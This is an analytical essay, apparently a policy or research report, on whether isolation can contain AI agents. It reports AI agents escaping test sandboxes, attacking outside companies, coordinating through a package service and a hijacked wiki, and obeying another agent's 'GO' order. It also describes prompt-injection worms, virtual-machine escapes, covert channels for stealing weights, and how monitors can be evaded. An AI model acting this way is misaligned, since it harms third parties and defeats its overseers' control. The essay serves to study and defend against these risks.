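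Mythos 5 is the hardest case to excuse because the model could evidently recognize signs of the real internet, but not in the middle of its task. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labeled 79 percent of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions.

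Stronger hints changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When extra evidence was added just before it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It took the next step about 45 percent of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to publish it.

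These results led Anthropic to withdraw part of its July explanation. It had taken Claude's statements that everything was simulated as evidence that Claude believed this, and it now thinks its claims were too strong for that evidence. The company's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Language models did much of the grading in these experiments, and a replay includes everything the model had already done, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

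The later tests don't show that each new model behaves better than the last. In one simulation, Anthropic gave models an exercise with no permitted solution and measured how often they took severely harmful actions.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
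| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows a clear improvement in the newest models, but they did somewhat worse in the exercise than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic advises caution about the exact percentages and the ranking. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and the newest models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A simulation can't establish whether they would be as careless on the real internet.

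Mythos 5 stands out in both Anthropic's exercise and AISI's test. AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in its test to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with Sol. This difference is probably less reliable than it looks, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

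Anthropic has a partial explanation for why Mythos 5 was worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one of them on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn the reward was to accept failure and leave the obstacle alone. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so it released that version. It now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

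## Which assumptions in AI safety plans depend on isolation?

Researchers proposed confining advanced AI years before any laboratory had a model that could break out of a test. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. People could still use its intelligence while leaving it very few ways to affect anything. Armstrong and his colleagues recommended physical controls in every case but concluded that these would not be enough, because a system much cleverer than the people reading its answers might persuade them to do things it can't do itself. The researchers thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

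Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wrote that containment requires that the AI not tamper with its environment without authorization and that testers' observations of it be accurate. They conceded that existing proposals seemed too burdensome for any project facing competition, but argued that lighter measures could still help. They wanted researchers to start early so that nobody would have to get containment right on the first attempt. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of such proposals, judged the concepts still too undeveloped for practical use.

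Isolating an AI, even perfectly, protects people only from that AI. Another developer can build a similar system without isolating it, and has a commercial reason to do so because an isolated AI is less useful. Laboratories already sell agents that browse the web and edit files, and they use agents to write their own software. But parts of their safety plans still assume isolation.

### What the companies have committed to

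Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which companies explain how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since published their own.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

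The policy's table of safeguards does not ask for an air gap. It recommends partial kinds of isolation, depending on what a model can do:

- For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, it suggests "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to prevent opportunistic theft of the weights.
- For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, or that could automate AI research, it suggests security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
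- For models with extensive access to sensitive systems, it suggests "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review", among other measures.

These are all recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet the standards against opportunistic theft and against sabotage by its own models, but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't say whether it expects to meet SL4.

SL4 is a level on the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The scale ranks levels of security by the attackers they should usually stop.

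| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

RAND's most demanding security level, SL5, includes completely isolated networks for training models and doing research on their weights. RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would require help from government security agencies.

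Google DeepMind uses the same scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use RAND's levels, but its layers of security for models with "High" capability include separated networks and isolated workloads. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

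Some of this isolation already exists and some is only a goal. Anthropic's policy change log (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces a 2024 list of planned security controls, "many" of which were already in place. The list includes research tools that give staff no direct access to the weights, and scanning of every incoming software package. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched what it calls moonshot projects to seek stronger protection through research into unconventional ways of stopping the best-funded attackers. These projects are part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

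Critics consider this a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the rewritten policy abandons unilateral promises to slow down or stop, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic kept one conditional promise. If it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay that model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

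These frameworks depend on six narrow claims, though no framework includes a promise to isolate a whole AI system. Five of the claims require something to stay disconnected from something else. The sixth, that a model can be switched off, can require a connection to stay in place.

### Dangerous abilities can be measured safely

A laboratory can find out whether a model can break into computers only by letting it try. This is safe only if neither the test environment nor any service it calls can reach outsiders. OpenAI's package service failed this requirement, as did the test environments in all four incidents covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

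Isolating models more completely would make these tests safer but less informative. A model in a sealed environment can't look anything up or get help, so it normally does no better there than it would with the tools and connections it has in deployment. The test therefore gives a lower limit on what the model can do in deployment, but a safety argument needs an upper limit. AISI left internet access on in its tests for this reason.

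The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A sealed environment could be a clue, since few real offices lack an internet connection. In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might be weakening the results of the alignment tests. This was its main disagreement with the company. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses all its important models, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

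If a test's isolation fails, outsiders depend on the model's restraint, on staff monitoring the test, and on their own defenses. Anthropic now tells its partners to state a test's limits as instructions, which strengthens the model's restraint without relying on isolation. The lower limit on *c* also remains valid, because a model that breaks into a real company has shown that it is able to.

### The model in use is the one somebody tested

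An assessment stays valid only if nothing relevant changes between testing and use, including the model's weights, system prompt, tools, saved notes and surrounding filters. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering showed that a change to the model can be released without its problems being caught. Anthropic's August report describes a case in which the safeguards were inadequate.

Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller models trained to catch attempts to get help with weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in this protection that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The discovery led the company to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although the rating stayed no higher than "low". During the gap, anyone who relied on the published description of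 the safeguards was assessing a system slightly different from the one deployed.

Under its policy, Anthropic reassesses its models every three to six months to keep up with change. Each report covers the models in use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using the day after that date may not appear in a full report for about seven months. A separate rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public.

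Internal models matter because they can do a great deal before any customer uses them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with those companies' permission. In a later progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

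This assumption is easier to replace than the others. A developer can record a fingerprint of the weights, the prompt and the filters at the time of the test, and later check that the running system still matches. The developer can also release changes in stages and withdraw them quickly. Customers of a cloud service can't make the comparison, so they need the developer or an auditor to do it.

### The weights cannot leave

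A hosted model has to answer requests from the public, so its weights can't be kept on an air-gapped system. The weights are safe from theft only if every path out is either closed to attackers or too slow to copy them.

Model weights are hard to steal over a slow channel because the file is so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need about 2,500 years over a covert channel carrying 100 bits per second. Lampson's fallback of limiting how much a covert channel can carry therefore works far better for weights than for a diagnosis, which fits in a few bytes.

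Isolation doesn't protect a model's weights from someone who is allowed to handle them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. Since May 2025, Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, has excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers it is meant to stop. The controls planned in 2024 still make an insider's work harder by requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to expose anyone who goes looking.

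Even if a model's weights never leave their servers, a rival can still copy part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers.

Most other safeguards depend on the assumption that the model won't be stolen. A thief could run it without the filters or monitoring, and the developer could not update it or switch it off. The thief would still need expensive computers to run it at scale, and the stolen model would gradually fall behind newer ones, but neither limit offers much protection if the model could help somebody make a weapon.

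### Separate copies cannot communicate

AI labs increasingly use one AI to check another's work. The check is much less useful if the two can coordinate on what to hide, or if a copy that finds a way around a restriction can pass it to other copies. Keeping them separate requires that they share no place where one can write and another can read.

It is hard to list every place where agents could exchange messages. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents passed messages through a package service that nobody had thought of as a means of communication. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes a case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. Some of them posed as one of its administrators. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it. An engineer who inspected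 every link between the agents' containers would not have found the wiki, because it belonged to somebody else. Any two agents with access to the open internet can probably find a way to leave each other messages.

Copies of one model can also fail together without exchanging a word, because they have the same training. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a harmful change with probability *q*, and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*. The chance that both miss it is

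*q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*).

If each reviewer errs with probability *q* = 0.1 and their errors are independent, both err on the same case 1 percent of the time. This rises to 5.5 percent if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 10 percent, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Cutting every channel between the reviewers prevents collusion but does not change *r*.

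Using different kinds of checks helps with both problems. A laboratory can use another developer's model as the second reviewer, apply rules that no argument can change, or leave the most important decisions to a person. An agent's inclinations also matter. OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack partly because they tended to help one another.

### Monitoring is beyond the model's reach

Anthropic's August report distinguishes two kinds of protection inside the company. Asynchronous monitoring reviews agents' actions afterward, while blocking interventions, such as sandboxes and reviews of new code, can stop an action beforehand. Both require that agents can't alter the records, the software that reads them, or the settings that determine which activity the software covers.

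Complete monitoring is still a goal. Anthropic's policy commits the company to reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps records of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, points to a section of the August report about an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Such agents can act without having to defeat a monitor. At OpenAI, agents gained control of parts of the company's research infrastructure, the kind of access this assumption rules out.

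Isolation can also weaken gradually, because separating an agent from its monitor gives less protection if the agent helped write the monitoring software. METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the four companies it assessed. If agents write much of the software, they will probably write some of the monitoring software, and the people responsible for it may understand it less well than they used to.

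Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate AI research, the models might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. Analysts should then examine carefully whether the models could have manipulated the evidence.

If internal monitoring failed, somebody outside might still notice, as Hugging Face did in July. But outsiders see only what reaches them, so they can't detect a model that spoils safety research or deliberately performs badly on it (sandbagging). Records held by a separate organization would help more, as long as the agents couldn't write to them.

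### The model can be switched off

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to an announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

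The bill's sponsors were working on it before the public knew about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, since a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives is dated July 13. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the incident, which fits the timing of its introduction, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

A kill switch might not have changed what happened at OpenAI, because the company could already have stopped its own tests at any time. When an alert led staff to the test in June, they saw no reason to stop it, and a legal duty to be able to stop it would not have given them a reason.

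The ability to shut down a model conflicts with isolation when the model runs outside the developer's own servers. A developer can turn off its own servers without any outside connection, if necessary by cutting the power, but it needs a channel to send a shutdown order to a robot in a warehouse or a model on a hospital's computer. Removing all such channels protects the hospital from intruders and mistaken shutdowns, but also prevents the developer from shutting the model down when there is good reason to. If the hospital keeps a channel, anyone who takes over the developer's account may be able to use it.

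A developer could try to avoid this by selling copies that stop unless they receive a signed renewal every *D* days. Nobody could then keep a dangerous copy running for longer than that just by unplugging the network cable. But shortening *D* to make shutdown orders take effect sooner also shortens the outage the hospital can withstand. With *D* = 7, a copy could keep running for up to a week after a shutdown order, and the hospital's copy could run through an outage of up to a week if it had just renewed. With *D* = 1, the order would take effect within a day, but an outage would also stop the hospital's copy within a day.

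Renewals also work only on people who can't modify the software. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can save a copy, remove any built-in check and keep the computer offline. A government can order the developer to stop distributing the weights and punish people for using them, but it can't recall the copies people have saved. For such a model, a kill switch therefore has to be a power to delay publication.

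If people can't switch off a copy of an AI system, they can still cancel its passwords, block its traffic or refuse its requests, as long as it depends on services they control. These measures don't work on a copy that has its own hardware and everything else it needs.

| Assumption | What must stay disconnected | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities can be measured safely | The test, and every service it calls, from outsiders | Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real companies | The model's restraint, staff watching the test, outsiders' defenses |
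| The tested model is the one in use | The model and its safeguards from unrecorded changes | An eleven-month gap in a safeguard | Fingerprints, staged release, quick withdrawal |
| The weights cannot leave | The weights from any wide path out, and from dishonest insiders | Leaks by people with legitimate access | The cost of running the model, and little else |
| Copies cannot communicate | Each copy from anything another can write to | Messages through a package service and a wiki | Different models, fixed rules, human reviewers |
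| Monitoring is beyond the model's reach | Records, monitoring software and its settings from agents | Unmonitored agents at Anthropic, control of infrastructure at OpenAI | Outside victims noticing, records held elsewhere |
| The model can be switched off | Nothing, since the order needs a connection | Published weights are beyond recall | Cancelled passwords, blocked traffic |

The assumptions in the table are not fully independent. If someone stole the weights, both monitoring and shutdown would fail, because the developer could not monitor or shut down the thief's copy. But changing a model without retesting it would not expose the weights or prevent the developer from shutting the model down. Protecting the weights would therefore be a good choice for a laboratory that could make only one of the six assumptions much more reliable.

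### Low risk for the wrong reason

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued first that the models probably can't do serious harm without anyone noticing. It then considered how likely the models are to have harmful goals and how likely its safeguards are to stop them. Anthropic thought the safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden harmful tendencies that appeared almost everywhere.

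Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk as of July had been low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

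Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. If Anthropic had been trying to control the result, it would presumably have removed that remark about its monitoring.

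A safety case can legitimately rely on a model's limited capabilities, since a weak model is fairly safe even in a badly sealed environment. That protection may not last as models become more capable. Under Anthropic's policy, the case for safety "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk first becomes plausible, but later it should also draw on compartmentalization, monitoring and evidence about the models' inclinations.

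The argument can weaken quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, to attempt it, and to get past the safeguards. If the chances of these are 1 percent, 10 percent and 20 percent, the overall risk is 1 in 5,000. If the next model is certainly capable and the other two figures stay the same, the risk rises to 1 in 50. To bring it back down, the company would have to make alignment and safeguards together a hundred times better in the time between the two models.

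The argument from capability also depends on isolation, because laboratories learn how capable a model is by testing it. These tests are becoming less useful for the most capable models. The security commentary on Anthropic's report notes that its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, similarly found in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly in publicly available models and becoming harder to measure.

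Tests of what a model is inclined to do can't easily replace isolation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on those tests. Cotra, who also helped investigate OpenAI's agents, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

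As models improve, more of the safety case has to come from monitoring, compartmentalization and control of the weights, which are the parts that METR trusted less. That change may already be due. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

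## How strong can isolation be made, and at what cost?

A laboratory that can no longer argue that its models are too weak to do serious harm has to rely more on isolation. Engineers disagree about how much isolation can do. Some blame the failures of 2026 on careless construction. Others think the usual tools can't contain a capable model even when set up carefully, or that no enclosure is enough for a model that looks for a way out. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who mostly avoids working on AI, set out to judge between these views in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026).

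### The case for building it properly

The best evidence that isolation works comes from Anthropic's products. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the standard components, including the hypervisor (the program that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart), held up, but its own traffic filter failed. This makes sense because skilled attackers have spent years attacking the standard components, and the makers have fixed the flaws they found. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are also outside the virtual machine, so they would still work if Claude gained complete control inside it.

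Anthropic later searched transcripts of its recent internal tests for escapes and reported that no model had broken out of the company's own sandbox. Models had used several configuration mistakes, but without compromising anything outside.

The summer's incidents don't refute this position, since Anthropic's partner had left a connection open and OpenAI had let every agent use one shared service. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in much the same way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

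Green largely agrees. He points out that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it did not install a weeks-old fix for a known operating system flaw. He also suspects that nobody had clear authority to overrule the researchers, because OpenAI's security chief is responsible for its products and the escapes happened in research. He concludes that because the laboratories had not done containment correctly, nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure were the problem.

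Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved. They would put additional money into control before alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

### The case against ordinary virtual machines

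The security writer Bruce Schneier says of containing an AI agent in a virtual machine, "It won't work" (*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026). He was commenting on a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which the model GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to convince the tester.

An ordinary virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its display and many features that hardly anyone uses. The program inside can send data to each imitated part, and a mistake in any of them may let the program escape. A reader's comment under Schneier's post reports that one flaw was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. A maintainer of the software thought the feature should be retired.

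Anthropic's account of dependable hypervisors described how its components had held up in products until May, whereas Trail of Bits told a model with unusual hacking skill to escape. The two accounts are compatible because a component can survive years of ordinary use and still fail that test. Anthropic appears to take the danger seriously, since it later moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models try to break its virtualization software so that it can fix the flaws they find.

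The Trail of Bits result applies only to ordinary virtual machines. The tester's closing advice, quoted in another comment, recommends virtualization software built to expose as little as possible, such as Firecracker. In the test, the agent could freeze a machine running Firecracker but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have escaped with more time. One failed attempt is little evidence of how strong Firecracker is, but it is reasonable evidence that Firecracker is stronger than ordinary virtual machines.

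### The case for models that don't look for a way out

People who emphasize alignment can accept all of this and still argue that a useful agent can't be sealed off, because it needs documents, tools and often the internet. Green compares a sandbox to a prison with perfect walls and an open front gate. The walls force everyone to use the gate, but somebody still has to inspect the visitors and packages.

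He quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes how hard that is in a research laboratory. A model in training may need hundreds of tools, and thousands of researchers keep changing the environments it works in. Any change can invalidate one of the security team's assumptions.

Agents also produce too much data for people to read, so other models have to inspect it. Green expects laboratories to use a cheaper and somewhat less capable model as a warden. The laboratory then has to trust the warden, which brings back the alignment problem that the sandbox was supposed to avoid. He finds it discouraging that when METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

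A warden is still easier to trust than the agent it watches, because it needs no tools or internet connection, it can come from another developer, and ordinary software with fixed rules can make some of the decisions. But isolation can't replace trustworthy models once large amounts of unpredictable data have to cross the boundary.

Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't explain why a model takes them. It blames much of this behavior on training tasks that reward cheating. In April, before the incidents came to light, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for defects.

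### Obedient agents

Green ends his essay by warning that agents may stay inside their sandboxes and still follow orders from someone who has no right to give them. Neither stronger isolation nor a model without bad intentions would remove this danger.

One of OpenAI's agents had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green imagines the same thing happening among personal assistants that read email and shared documents. A hidden instruction could make each assistant pass it to the next, like a computer worm. He thinks this will eventually happen even to Muse, Meta's personal agent, whose design he praises. Muse runs in a container and can't read the user's passwords, and the software that approves its actions runs outside the container.

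Suppose each agent that follows the instruction sends it to *m* others, and each of those follows it with probability *q*. The instruction spreads if *mq* is greater than 1. If *q* is 0.1 percent, about the rate at which a single attempt succeeds against Claude Opus 4.7, each agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. At the average of 19.6 percent in the INFUSE benchmark, six would be enough. These averages probably understate how easily a worm could spread, because they cover many different texts, while a worm carries one that works, and copies of the same model tend to follow the same text.

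So far this is a prediction. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but Green knows of no case of this happening outside research.

### What the stronger designs guarantee

**One-way links.** A one-way network link, or data diode, typically has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing to transmit with, so no software fault can make it send data back. If a hospital's model had only an inward link, documents could enter but no patient record could leave over the network. A document could still contain hidden instructions that corrupt the model's answers, and doctors could read those answers only on screens inside the enclosure. An outward link can carry logs to a monitoring computer without giving outsiders a way in, but it could also carry patient records out. Ordinary downloads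 don't work over either kind of link because they require replies.

**Verified kernels.** The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what each program can access. In 2009, researchers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that the code of a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. The proof covers every case, including those that testing would miss. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 keeps programs from reading or altering each other's data. These proofs assume the hardware works as described, and they don't rule out leaks through timing, which Lampson warned about. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for Linux, so extending such a proof to the systems that run most AI would be an enormous job. A verified kernel also would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, since they left through a service they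 had permission to use.

*Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) describes Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for containing models that could threaten humanity. Its designers worry that such a model might study the hypervisor or the hardware and learn how to subvert them. They would therefore design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage, and remove features that leak information or permit such study. If this failed, a mechanical switch could disconnect the network cables, or the operators could flood the data center.

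Cutting a cable is the most dependable part of the Guillotine proposal because it works even if all the software is compromised. But somebody has to decide to do it, and OpenAI could have disconnected its agents weeks before it did. Guillotine would also require specially designed hardware, and a laboratory under competitive pressure may not wait for it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, proposes the most general approach. It would treat the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats an unknown program, and assume nothing about how it behaves. A separate program, called the reference monitor, would check every action against a written policy and allow or refuse it.

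The guarantee holds only if the policy is right, the monitor and the system under it work correctly, and every action goes through the monitor. Under those conditions, a forbidden action can't happen, whether it comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own objectives. OpenAI blocked direct connections but let the package service make requests for the agents, so those requests bypassed the check.

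Tightening a policy can't undo earlier progress. If the policy permits no harmful actions, removing permissions can't make it permit any. Retraining a model, however, can undo earlier progress. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did better than Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's tests and worse in another.

Writing the policy is the hard part. A reference monitor can't enforce "Don't share sensitive data" until somebody defines "sensitive", and an agent's task can change while it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an open research problem. It also rejects letting another language model decide, because nobody could prove what that model would permit. A reference monitor therefore suits a narrow job, such as booking appointments, better than an open-ended request.

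### What changed after the summer

In August, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

- Tests run without internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model, and the keys for it stay outside the test environment.
- Testers check the seal before every evaluation. Beforehand, they also have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
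- Prompts phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction remains valid if the environment turns out to be misconfigured.
- A monitor follows each run live. If the run goes outside its permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.

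Nobody can rerun the summer with these practices in place, so the table gives a judgment on each, based on what the laboratories disclosed.

| Practice | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | No, the testers thought this was already so | Yes, if it had ruled out the package service | Yes, but AISI had chosen access for realism |
| Checking the seal | Yes | Only if the check included an escape attempt | No, the connection was deliberate |
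| Limits as instructions | Probably some of the harm | Doubtful, agents knew the attack was out of scope | Unclear |
| Live alarm that ends the run | Probably | Probably | Probably, well before the third day |
| Confirming that the task has a solution | Not when the practice machine failed during the run | Probably much of the behavior | Some of it |

The easiest way to prevent Anthropic's incidents would have been to try once to contact an outside computer from inside the environment, which would have revealed the open connection. OpenAI's rebuilt service would have passed that check and still let agents out. A much better test for that kind of environment is to have a model try to escape, because the model looks for channels that the testers didn't list.

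The live alarm helps in the widest range of cases, particularly if it acts without human approval. OpenAI's June alarm left the decision to staff, who let the test continue. Anthropic's classifier for its own evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human.

A monitor is much more effective if it ends the task the first time it catches a forbidden attempt, instead of only blocking that attempt. Claude Code's automatic check catches 83 percent of overeager actions. Suppose a monitor catches forbidden attempts at the same rate, and that attempts are independent. If it only blocks what it catches, an agent that makes ten attempts has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83¹⁰). If the first catch ends the task, the chance is 17 percent, because the agent gets through only if its first attempt succeeds.

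An automatic stop also ends some harmless runs. The same check wrongly blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands. If an alarm wrongly ended 0.4 percent of runs, it would have stopped about 560 harmless ones among the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed, six of which were affected. That error rate is acceptable for tests that a laboratory can repeat, but much less so for a hospital assistant in the middle of a task.

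Blocking an agent's commands can even protect an attacker. Willison describes an attack on Claude Code that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August. In a few runs, Claude detected that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it. The automatic check had allowed the program to start but blocked the command to end it. Rehberger recommends a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic for any agent that works unattended.

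### What isolation costs

The most obvious drawback of isolation is that the system can do less. Anthropic now rules out by default any test that needs the live internet, unless the company and the tester can show that they would reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. AISI's test would need this exception. The engineer quoted by Green says that a training environment has to include the parts of the real world that matter for the task. Leaving them out can teach a model behavior that doesn't hold up in use, so a laboratory that isolates training too strictly might make its models less reliable after deployment.

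Sealed tests are also less realistic and can make a model more likely to notice that it is being tested. That awareness matters most to people who want to rely on a model's inclinations instead of isolation.

A sandbox needs fixes like any other software, but an isolated system receives them more slowly. The Linux flaws that let the agent freeze the Firecracker machine had already been fixed in newer versions, as had the flaw OpenAI left in its rebuilt service. A laboratory that cuts a test environment off from updates may leave in place the flaws a model needs to escape.

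Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for security. Corporate security teams asked why the software that monitors employees' computers for intruders couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic, the isolation that contains Claude also keeps that software out, so the virtual machine looks like a single opaque program. Administrators can retrieve activity records afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. A company that wants both strong isolation and live monitoring has to build the monitoring into the isolation layer or give its existing software a channel through it, which must then be counted among the system's channels.

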